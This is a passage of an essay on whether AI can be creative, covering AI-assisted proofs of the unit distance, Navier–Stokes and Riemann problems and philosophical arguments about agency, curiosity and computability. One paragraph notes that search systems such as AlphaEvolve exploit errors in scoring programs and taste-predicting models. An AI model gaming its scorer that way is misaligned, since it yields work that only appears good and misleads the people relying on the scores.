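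A grid with closer spacing does better. Two points that are *a* steps apart in one direction and *b* in the other lie √(*a*² + *b*²) steps apart. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If we shrink the grid until √65 steps make one unit, about 8*n* pairs are one unit apart, compared with about 2*n* in the ordinary grid. Erdős chose such numbers carefully and got *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* pairs, where *C* is a constant. The term *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

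In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For some fixed δ greater than 0, there are infinitely many values of *n* for which an arrangement has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *b*i, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more elaborate number systems, whose extra symmetries create more unit distances. In effect it built a grid in many dimensions and flattened it onto the plane. To show that suitable number systems exist, it used tools that algebraic number theorists knew well but that nobody had expected to matter for points on a plane.

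Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new, but the number theorist Arul Shankar credited it with "original ingenious ideas". Both can be right, because a surprising use of old tools is a standard case of combinational creativity. Scientific American judged that the result would deserve a top journal if people had found it without AI. But the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood noted that the literature already contained very similar ideas, which the model hadn't credited.

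Human taste seems to have hindered the search for a counterexample, because most experts agreed with Erdős and spent more effort trying to prove his conjecture than trying to refute it. Wood thinks the experts who later studied the model's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same amount of time looking for one. Jacob Tsimerman, another of these experts, thinks AIs have an edge because they can pursue difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

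No outside scoring program guided the search. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a companion paper by outside mathematicians, the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the explanation. Over hundreds of pages of reasoning, the model must have discarded its own dead ends. That makes the proof better evidence of machine selection than FunSearch's record, since a separate program selected among FunSearch's candidates. The evidence is weaker, though, because outside experts saw only an edited version of the reasoning. OpenAI had also tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so this success may not be typical of its performance.

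### Navier–Stokes

People chose much more of the route to the next breakthrough. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine reports, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents under their direction had found one. In their proof, a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. The search took 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

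OpenAI began the work after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Such rumours help in deciding which problems are worth assigning to 10,000 agents. By then, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which makes Claude, had spent about a year working on fluid equations with Claude, Codex and other models. The two sides disagree about what they told each other, which makes it hard to divide the credit.

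Buckmaster and Alpöge built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Tao (2026) outlines. One adds a small, rapid ripple to an existing flow, and the slower motion amplifies the ripple until it takes over. Then one adds a finer ripple, and so on until the flow blows up. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could do this only with an outside force that wasn't perfectly smooth. With significant help from AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge made the force smooth for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations for fluids without friction.

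In November they proved that a Navier–Stokes fluid can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes their strategy as one of the expected paths to the result. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. Human experts had already identified both strategies as promising, and AI helped carry them out.

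### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some trivial cases, every zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lies on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

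On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It also covers the *generalized* hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed that its theorem matches the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and run the proof through several independently written checkers.

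*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for *function fields*, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses repeated zeros, such as *x* = 2 in (*x* − 2)³ = 0, which counts three times. Differentiation reveals such zeros, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so it was unclear how to carry the argument over to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

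Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and he found a setting for the real problem that resembled the toy one. Claude then suggested a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each link imitating a repeated zero. It proposed √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would take 1,000 links. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

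Alpöge's employer sells Claude, and nobody else has described the work from the inside, so outsiders can't easily check his account. But even by that account, a specialist chose the starting ideas and the setting. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

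An earlier attempt suggests how much of the effort is wasted. In the summer of 2026, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. Anthropic reports that Claude used 60 subagents. Two developed the key mathematical ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, and 13 served as checkers.

The Riemann proof also contains a lot of waste. Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, have already rewritten it in about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 of its original length (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Poincaré's ideal inventor, by contrast, doesn't make useless combinations. Lean checks whether steps are valid, not whether they are needed, so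 a search that relies on it can reach a great result very wastefully.

### A map of five proofs

Many mathematicians have said that proofs found with AI draw on more areas of mathematics than human proofs do. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this with Claude's help by comparing five proofs written in Lean. Two were AI proofs, of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The other three were found by people and proved Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

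Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. Software then assigned each Lean file to a field based on the file's name and the names of the results in it. His first measure is the effective number of fields, which works like the effective number of plots in a set of stories. His second is the share of links that cross between fields, where a link is one step using another. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with the equivalent of 12 fields and 29% of its links crossing between fields.

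These figures fit the idea that the model recombined a very wide range of existing mathematics, but they are rough. Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician, and his software sorted the Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs more crudely than the others. Five proofs are also too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the theorem, since the Riemann hypothesis might need many fields no matter who proved it. If most of Alpöge's 17 million lines are unnecessary, a map of a shorter version could look different.

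The map also doesn't separate new connections from routine ones. A step in number theory that uses ordinary algebra may count as a cross-field link, even if mathematicians have made the same link thousands of times. Zador's map has no baseline like the one Uzzi and colleagues used for journals, where they compared how often each pairing occurred with how often it would occur by chance.

Whether the connections were new matters because, according to Zador, Tao said in March 2026 that solving such a problem would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, about five weeks before the proof arrived, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

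The October forecast was clearly wrong, but the one from March may turn out to be right. Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. After a very early look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work in two existing fields, arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which links number theory to the study of symmetry. But Alpöge calls one of his two starting ideas "new and shocking". Carrying Stepanov's argument over to whole numbers through theta lifts could also be the sort of new connection Tao had in mind.

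Nobody understands the proof well enough to tell whether it contains a new idea or is an enormous, well-chosen combination of old ones. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) used three AI models to help write a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Its second version reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright.

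### Answers without understanding

Some critics think such a proof is hardly an achievement. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use. The two used to come together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce the first without the second. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a real solution needs both, so they consider OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result only an answer. Their *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* extends the objection to Alpöge's proof.

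Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof that came with it. Mathematicians who study the written version may therefore be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked. Alpöge released no paper. He first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke and gave the length as about 60,000.

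Tao (2026) raised a related worry five days before OpenAI's announcement. A proof that fluids never blow up, or an example in which they do, would hardly change weather forecasting. Much of the problem's value lay in the advances it might lead to, and Tao feared that a mainly AI-generated solution would "contaminate" the problem as a source of such advances. If mathematicians stop working on a problem once they know the answer, they may never develop the theory that a slower solution would have required.

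"Empty" is too strong, though. Number theorists have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized form. They can now drop that assumption from the theorems the new proof covers, whether or not anyone understands the proof. People can also learn from a result that first comes as a bare answer. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that the mathematician Youness Lamzouri confirmed Claude's summer result by a more intuitive method and then went further. He compares Claude to big machines that dig up a treasure from an archaeological site, while people dig carefully because they want to know how the treasure got there.

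Mathematicians have already learned something from the unit distance proof. Thomas Bloom, who contributed to the companion paper, gave "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether they now understand discrete geometry better, because number theory turned out to have much more to offer the field than they had suspected. De Toffoli and Duede's objection is therefore strongest against the Riemann proof in its present state, and it will weaken if people manage to explain that proof. Their objection also concerns what mathematicians gain from the proof, which is a separate matter from whether a creator must understand its own work.

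### Who asks the questions

People posed all three problems. Erdős asked about unit distances in 1946, Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the Navier–Stokes question was famous long before the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving it. For Poincaré, choosing included deciding what was worth looking at, and people had made much of that choice before any model started work.

In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recalls a colleague who argued, less than a week after the Riemann announcement, that AI isn't creative because no AI has independently come up with a question as prestigious as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström accuses the colleague of moving the goalposts and replies that AI couldn't have passed this test yet, almost by definition. Questions become prestigious through a social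 process that takes years, and the best models have been capable of independent research in mathematics for less than one year.

This reply is a good reason to conclude little from the lack of a famous AI question, but it isn't evidence that models can produce good ones. Mathematicians could test that without waiting decades. They could mix questions from models with questions from people, hide the source, and see which ones other researchers choose to work on over the next year or two. This test would measure taste directly, which none of the three proofs does. It would also be a fairer comparison than one with Riemann, since very few mathematicians have asked a question as important as his.

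### Where there is no checker

Lean can certify that a theorem is true, but it can't determine whether the theorem is interesting, so mathematicians rely on their own taste to judge that. In the arts, nearly every judgment depends on taste. A program can check the metre of a sonnet or the rules of a fugue, but a work that passes these checks can still be dull.

Readers, editors and critics are the obvious substitutes, but they are slow. A generate-and-test system may score a million proposals. If each were a story that took ten minutes to read, one person reading for 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to read them all. Dividing the work among many readers would help only if they judged by similar standards, and the general readers in Chakrabarty's study hardly agreed about quality.

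Developers can instead score texts with a model trained to predict which ones people will like. That is fast enough, but the predictions will sometimes be wrong, and a search for high scores tends to find the errors. AlphaEvolve found such errors even in scoring programs that mathematicians had written for precise problems. A model that predicts readers' taste is much easier to exploit. For example, it might overrate stories with a certain kind of wistful last line, and the search would then produce many stories that end that way. Even a model that predicted current taste perfectly would give low scores to work that, like Schoenberg's, needs a new standard.

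The remaining option is for an artist to choose. A novelist can ask a model for twenty versions of a scene and reject nineteen, or all twenty, for reasons that no scoring program contains. But the novelist has to read them first, so this kind of search can try only dozens of combinations, while FunSearch could try a million. The model's taste therefore matters more in fiction than in mathematics, because most of its proposals have to be worth reading.

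## Whether creativity needs an agent who understands

A novelist who rejects a model's drafts does so for reasons. Some philosophers think that creativity has to involve an *agent*, meaning something that acts on purposes of its own. (Whether the AI programs known as "agents" are agents in this sense is the point in dispute.) Their argument runs:

1. A new and valuable thing is creative only if an agent made it by exercising that agency.
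2. Generative models are not agents.

Therefore nothing that a generative model makes by itself is creative, however new or valuable it is.

In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Katherine Thomson-Jones (2026) argues that AI models aren't creative because they lack agency. She rejects an older version of the objection, that computers can't be creative because they strictly follow rules, since artists can be creative while following rules. Georges Perec, for example, wrote a novel without the letter *e*. Thomson-Jones grants that models produce genuinely new things and seem more like agents than any earlier program did. But she argues that their rules only model certain functions of agency, and that following such rules can't amount to having agency.

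A computer model of something sometimes has the property it models. A model of an adding machine really adds, but a model of a storm produces no rain. If agency is a matter of pursuing goals and correcting mistakes, a program that models it may also have it, as with adding. If agency requires feeling or consciousness, the program may only model it, as with the storm. Premise 2 therefore depends on what agency is, as well as on what the programs do.

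Berys Gaut's earlier account is easier to test because it has separate parts. Gaut says that a creative process must show *flair*. Helliwell, in *Can AI Create with flair?*, finds four requirements in his work, each of which excludes a particular case:

- *A relevant purpose* excludes the person who accidentally knocks over the paint.
- *Some understanding or skill* excludes mechanical searching. Gaut's example is Charles Goodyear, who mixed raw rubber with one available material after another before he discovered vulcanisation.
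- *Judgment in applying rules* excludes painting by numbers.
- *An ability to evaluate the work* excludes a chimpanzee that keeps adding paint until its trainer takes the picture away.

Helliwell argues that AI can have flair if skill can substitute for understanding. An image model starts from random noise, but its training shapes the result, so the picture isn't pure luck. The model has learned, through repeated practice, to do something that most programs can't. Gaut sometimes requires "understanding or skill" and sometimes only understanding. The difference matters because anyone can observe skill in a performance, while philosophers disagree about what would show that a machine understands.

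Gaut called Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, the epitome of uncreative play because it searched through enormous numbers of positions. Helliwell doubts that AlphaGo can be dismissed as easily. It searched too, but its networks had learned which moves were promising and which positions were good. Whether a search is mechanical seems to be a matter of degree, and flair may be too.

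### A cat, evolution and a dream

In *Original Creativity, Associative Creativity, and AI*, Deng (2024) imagines a cat that walks across a keyboard and happens to type the same poem that a poet has written. Nobody would call the cat a creative writer, so a definition of creativity that considers only the product seems to leave something out.

It is less clear that intention is the missing ingredient, because the cat also lacks any ability to write poems. If it pressed keys at random on a 27-key keyboard, its chance of typing a particular 100-character poem would be about one in 10¹⁴³, and no better the next day. A language model can write a passable poem almost every time someone asks. Brainard defends the agency requirement in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, but points out that a houseplant grows towards the window neither by accident nor on purpose. Models might be like the plant,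 in which case the example of the cat wouldn't show whether they can be creative.

Evolution is a harder case. It has no intentions, yet it has repeatedly produced new and effective structures, such as wings and eyes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boden and the psychologist Rudolf Arnheim are willing to call natural processes creative. Gaut isn't, and other defenders of the agency requirement point out that "This sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense. But "Evolution is creative" doesn't, perhaps because evolution, unlike a sunset, keeps producing ways around obstacles.

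People also do some creative work unintentionally. Paul McCartney woke one morning with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head, and spent weeks asking people whether he had unknowingly taken it from another song. A defender of agency can say that the creative act came afterwards, when McCartney recognised that the tune was good, checked that it wasn't someone else's and wrote the words. But on that view the melody, which most people would consider the best part of the song, was only raw material for the creative act.

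Pearson and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan that would apply to the dream. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the strings harmonise, and this is not an accident even if the player had no particular sound in mind. Similarly, a songwriter's life and practice tune the dreaming mind, and training tunes a network. Pearson and colleagues object that a single good result could still be a fluke. They propose that when we call something creative, we infer that it has an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random.

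On this view, intentions are evidence of creativity and not a requirement for it. When people say what they are going to make, make it, and then explain how, we can be fairly sure they weren't just lucky. Repeated success and adapting to obstacles are also evidence. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but the long work of planning *Wuthering Heights* shows that she didn't just get lucky.

| Case | New and valuable result | Maker intended it | Maker could do it again |
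|---|---|---|---|
| A cat types a poem | Yes | No | No |
| Evolution produces a wing | Yes | No | Yes |
| A songwriter dreams a tune | Yes | Not while asleep | Probably |
| A language model writes a good story | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

The last column fits the first three cases better than the column on intention does, at least for readers who think evolution is creative. But the proposal has two problems. Pearson and colleagues require the ability to be goal-directed yet describe evolution as blind, so they can include evolution only if "goal-directed" means little more than "not random". Their account might also have to count Deep Blue as creative, since it could repeatedly find strong new moves. Anyone who agrees with Gaut about Deep Blue will want a further requirement, and critics of AI have proposed at least three.

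### Intention and choice

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024) that art results from making many choices. He estimates that a writer makes roughly one choice per word, so a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, while someone who asks a model for the story in 100 words makes about 100. The model can fill in the rest by averaging other writers' choices, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. Chiang thinks the small choices matter too, and doubts that a thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another that meant the same.

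This is a good argument against giving the person who typed the request much credit. Chiang allows for exceptions, such as the film director Bennett Miller, who repeatedly revised his requests and generated more than 100,000 images with DALL·E 2 to get 20 for an exhibition. The journalist Matteo Wong, in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024), complains that Chiang does not allow for the many ways people might use the technology. The Miller example shows that this is overstated, but Chiang does think such cases will be rare, because companies want to sell programs that produce a lot from very little effort. He expanded on the argument in a talk at Princeton in March 2025, according to the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*.

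Counting choices is a weaker argument against the model itself. A model picks every token from a large set of alternatives, so it makes more than 10,000 picks to write a 10,000-word story. Chiang says a writer's choices can be unconscious, so he can't dismiss the model's picks just because they weren't conscious. Art also doesn't always take many choices. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp bought a urinal, signed it with a false name and submitted it to an exhibition. Chiang needs the idea that artists choose for a purpose. He does hold that using language requires an intention to communicate, and that ChatGPT has no more of this than the autocomplete on a phone.

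The best reply is that current systems do much of what people do when they choose for a purpose. In 2023, Brainard cited a finding by Microsoft researchers that GPT-4 had no "inner dialogue" in which to work through a problem and didn't criticise its own answers unless a user asked. She contrasted this with the philosopher Monroe Beardsley's description of artists, who judge each new idea by how it fits what they have already done. Her evidence is out of date, because models now work in steps, drop approaches that fail and check results, as in the work on Erdős's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

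Planning, revising and rejecting drafts don't prove that a system has intentions, and Thomson-Jones could say that these are just more functions of agency for a program to model. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* similarly argues that agents built on language models can achieve some kinds of creativity when judged by what they produce, but remain limited when judged by their process. Still, the more of these functions a system performs, the more the objection depends on something nobody can observe in its work.

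Critics can point out that people set the goals, a difference anyone can observe. People chose the problems in both mathematical examples, and Brainard had to ask ChatGPT for the sonnet about cheese she discusses. But people often create to order too. Bach wrote many of his cantatas because his job in Leipzig required a steady supply. He still had far more freedom than a chatbot answering a request, because he could decide a good deal about each cantata and could have looked for another job. A program that spends days on a loosely worded task, choosing its own intermediate goals, falls somewhere between the two. If agency comes in degrees like this, premise 2 and the flat claim that AI systems are agents are both too simple.

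### Curiosity

In *What is Creativity?*, Brainard argues that creativity requires curiosity as well as agency. She imagines two carpenters who build equally beautiful dollhouses. One follows a plan from a library book exactly, while the other starts with only a vague idea and works out the design as she goes. Brainard explains why only the second is creative with a principle of Gaut's, that creative people can't know in advance both exactly what they will make and exactly how they will make it. Creating is therefore partly a matter of finding something out, and she argues that a creative person must be partly motivated by the desire to do so. She accordingly defines creativity as a kind of successful exploration.

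ChatGPT's sonnet on cheese was recognisably a sonnet, and Brainard found it funny. But the program had no interest in cheese before she asked, and she argues that what a model learns doesn't matter to it. She limits this conclusion to models publicly available in summer 2023. Part of her evidence is that ChatGPT denied having preferences, which is weak evidence because developers can train a model to describe itself either way.

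Some creative people seem to have had other motives. The engineer Paul MacCready said he worked on human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to pay his debts, and James Watson and Francis Crick wanted to beat the chemist Linus Pauling to the structure of DNA. Gaut uses these examples against the view that creative people must value creativity for its own sake. They don't refute Brainard, who says only that curiosity must be part of the motive. MacCready presumably did want to know how to make human-powered flight work, even if only to win the money.

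However, if curiosity can serve another goal in this way, a machine can meet the requirement much more easily. The robot chemist in Liverpool, for example, sought information that would help it find a better catalyst. Brainard could reply that the robot didn't care what it found. Her requirement would then have two parts, seeking information and caring about it, and only the first affects what the robot discovers.

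Researchers could test the first part. The philosopher Lani Watson suggests that people who turn down free information about something generally shouldn't be called curious about it. An experimenter could give an AI system several unfinished problems, then some free time in a digital library with no instructions. If the system returned to the problems, read about them and used what it learned, it would be behaving like a curious person. If it did nothing until the next request, that would support Brainard. The experimenter would have to make sure that developers hadn't trained the system to browse.

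### Something lived to express

The remaining version of the objection is Ferguson's verdict on AI, that art expresses a life and a program hasn't had one. Deng gives this a theoretical basis by separating *associative* creativity, which rearranges existing elements, from *original* creativity, which starts from what an experience feels like to the person having it. Deng grants that AI excels at the first but denies it can achieve the second, because no two people feel exactly the same thing and a program feels nothing. This argument has an implausible consequence. If an unrepeatable feeling is enough to make a poem's source original, then a heartfelt greeting-card verse is as original in that respect as a sonnet by Keats.

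Chiang's version doesn't require the result to be unusual. He agrees that most of what people write isn't particularly original, but calls this irrelevant. People have said "I'm sorry" countless times, yet a sincere apology still means something because of who says it and when. Likewise, he thinks a work of art made from familiar parts is new because a particular person drew on their own life to make it. Chiang accepts much of the remix thesis but still rejects the conclusion that AI can match human creativity.

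Brainard adds an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf. El Greco painted strangely elongated figures. Suppose we learned that astigmatism had kept him from noticing this. The paintings would be just as haunting, but Wolf thinks we should judge El Greco differently, because he couldn't see in them what we see. Brainard thinks the same applies to a poem praising cheese by an author who can't taste.

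But Deng concedes that people can't reliably detect the feeling behind a work, and that many artists struggle to explain it themselves. Pearson and colleagues quote the psychologist Teresa Amabile, who argues that judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from. Someone who admires an arrangement of stones on a beach may stop calling it creative after learning that waves put them there, but has no reason to find it less beautiful.

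How much the maker's life matters depends on what the work is for. An apology is worthless if nobody is sorry, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author felt. Fiction can be like either. The novelist Kazuo Ishiguro said in his Nobel lecture that stories are about one person telling another how something feels and asking whether it feels the same to them. A reader who wants that can't get it from a program with no feelings, however well it writes, but a reader who wants a clever murder mystery for a train journey may lose nothing.

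The computer scientist Simon Colton imagines a program that writes 10,000 symphonies in an hour, all different and all worthy of Beethoven. He predicts that the classical music world would take little interest. If he is right, AI could write symphonies as good as those of great composers and still have little influence on musical culture, because influence depends partly on what people want from a composer. The evidence on labels gives this only limited support, since the AI label in Abel's experiment lowered ratings but did not reduce the time people spent reading.

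### What each side has to give up

If creativity requires intention, curiosity or experience, then it takes more than copying, transforming and combining, and the recombination argument fails at premise 3. Remix theorists could accept this fairly easily, since Lethem chose his borrowed sentences to make a case he believed in, and Söderberg had a point to make about Bush and Blair. But the theorists would have to stop saying that a model does just what a person does when it emulates earlier pictures and makes its own versions.

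If they instead denied that agency is necessary, the difference between Daft Punk and a program that shuffled the same samples would have to lie in selection, which isn't one of the three operations either.

The objection from agency also has a drawback for AI's critics. Its conclusion applies to a model's work "however new or valuable it is", so it can't show that the work is any worse. It bears on whether AI uses the same kind of process as people, but leaves open whether AI can match a single human work or the work of a whole culture. A film studio could accept the objection and still replace its writers with AI. Brainard accepts this limit. She concludes that AI can create without being creative, and treats whether such work could make human creativity obsolete as a separate question.

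### What AI can make and what to call it

Some of the dispute is about what "creative" means. The word could be replaced with two others, "inventive" for anything that reliably produces new and valuable things, and "authorial" for an agent that does so on purpose and understands the result. Many people on both sides could then agree that current models are inventive in some fields, and would argue only about whether they are authorial.

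How people use the word "creative" doesn't settle which of these meanings it should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only a handful of philosophers explicitly endorse the agency requirement, and that none of the psychologists it cites mention it. Pearson and colleagues found that the phrase "creative AI" became much more common in books after about 2017, in data that end in 2022. They admit that some of those books' writers may have been denying that AI is creative. In any case, wider use of the phrase isn't evidence that the programs' abilities have changed.

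Views about who can be creative have also changed before. Bozenhard describes in *Criss-Crossing Creativity* how the ancient Greeks credited new poetry to the gods. In Plato's *Ion*, poets can compose well only what the Muse drives them to, so by the standards of the time people lacked the relevant kind of agency. The word "creativity" seems to date only from 1875, when a historian used it to describe Shakespeare. This history shows that people could come to count machines as creative, but it doesn't show that they would be right to do so.

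Other parts of the dispute are about facts. If a model plans a story, researchers should be able to find the intended ending inside the network before the model has written it, and changing that ending there should change the earlier scenes. If a model rejects drafts for reasons, the reasons it gives should predict what it rejects next time. If a model has its own aims, it should be somewhat consistent in what it works on when nobody tells it what to do. Positive results would weaken premise 2 for anyone who thinks agency depends on how a system works, but they wouldn't persuade someone who thinks it requires feeling.

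Agency may also affect the work itself. Human artists often stick with a preoccupation for decades, which is one reason their work differs from everyone else's. The leading models give similar answers to one another. Researchers could test whether agency matters by giving some copies of a model lasting projects, separate memories and the freedom to turn down requests, then comparing their stories with those of ordinary copies. If the first group's stories were much more varied and just as good, even people who judge only the product would have a reason to care about agency.

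## Whether anything in human creativity is beyond AI in principle

Even if the objection from agency is right, it puts no limit on what AI can make. Some philosophers and computer scientists think there is no such limit, and that nothing in human creativity is beyond AI. Their usual argument doesn't depend on remixing:

1. People create with their brains, which are physical systems.
2. A computer with enough time and memory can compute what any physical system does.
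3. A program that computed what a creative brain does would produce equally creative work.

Therefore some possible program can match human creativity.

### The argument from computability

Dualists deny premise 1. In 1637 René Descartes argued that people must have an immaterial soul, partly because no machine could arrange words to answer whatever someone says to it, as even the dullest person can. Chatbots can now do this, so it no longer supports his argument. Modern dualists mostly argue from consciousness, which is a weaker reason to expect a limit on what machines can write or paint.

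Premise 2 has more serious opponents. In 1936 Turing described a single machine that could carry out any step-by-step calculation, given the right instructions. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary computer could do it too, but might take vastly longer. Deutsch's claim is about the laws of physics, so a future discovery could overturn it.

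The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks the human brain can do something no program can. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can nevertheless see that this statement is true, and he looks for the source of that ability in undiscovered physics. Critics reply that we only know the statement is true if we know the rules are consistent. If a mathematician's reasoning followed enormously complicated rules, the mathematician might have no way to tell whether they were consistent. The AI proofs of 2026 don't refute Penrose, since a proof that Lean accepts stays within formal rules, but few logicians or neuroscientists accept his argument.

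Brains also vary continuously, while digital computers work in separate steps, so a simulation would drift away from the brain it copied. Turing considered this problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by imagining an analogue machine that is asked for the value of π. A digital computer can't predict exactly what the machine will print, but it can choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two apart. Similarly, a simulation of Beethoven might write a different Tenth Symphony from the one he would have written, but it could be just as good.

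Premise 3 is fairly safe if we only care about what the program makes, because a simulated poet's poem is still a poem. The simulated poet would need a body, or a simulated world to live in, but those are physical too.

Anyone can write a program that prints *Hamlet*. The argument from brains implies that some program could also write a new play, but it doesn't help anyone find that program or build a computer that can run it. If a simulation had to track individual quantum particles, an ordinary computer might need 2³⁰⁰ numbers to describe just 300 particles with two states each, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A much coarser description, perhaps of neurons and their connections, may well be enough, but nobody knows how coarse it can be.

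### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The best-known denial that machines can create comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever" to originate anything, and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. In the same notes, though, she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could work on.

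Turing answered in his 1950 paper that Lovelace had no evidence that machines could do more than they were told to, which doesn't show that they can't. To the claim that a machine never does anything really new, he replied that people can't be certain their own original work didn't just grow out of what they were taught or follow from well-known principles. This is close to the recombination argument and also leaves out differences in skill.

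Turing also said that machines often surprised him, mainly because he had calculated carelessly. That kind of surprise seems to be weak evidence of creativity, since a broken calculator can be surprising too. His better point was that people don't see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it. Euclid's theorems all follow from his axioms, yet finding them took a lot of work. Designers can therefore learn new things from a machine that only works out the consequences of its instructions.

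Training has since made Lovelace's remark false if we read it literally. OpenAI's researchers couldn't have ordered a program, step by step, to disprove Erdős's conjecture, because they didn't know how to disprove it. Turing expected something like this. He proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and educating it, and thought its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside.

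Turing compared most human minds to a pile of uranium below its critical size, because an idea that enters such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in return. In a small number of minds, one idea can set off a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could build a machine that does this, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that they could.

### Deutsch's position

Deutsch accepts the argument from computability but thinks AI developers have misunderstood creativity. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he wrote that some program must be able to do whatever a brain does, and he blamed bad philosophy for the failure to write it. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists notice a problem, guess at explanations, and then criticise and test their guesses, rather than deriving theories from data.

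Deutsch's example is the calendar. Every date he had seen, out of thousands, was in a year beginning with "19", until the years began with "20". The change didn't surprise him, and he expected the next year beginning with "19" to come 17,000 years later, although nobody has ever lived through such a gap. He expected this because he knew how calendars work, not because he was extending the pattern he had seen.

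A language model would also predict that 2000 follows 1999, because it has learned how counting works. Deutsch could reply that it learned this from people who already had the explanation. The example therefore doesn't settle whether training can lead a model to an explanation nobody has written down, which is what he and his opponents disagree about.

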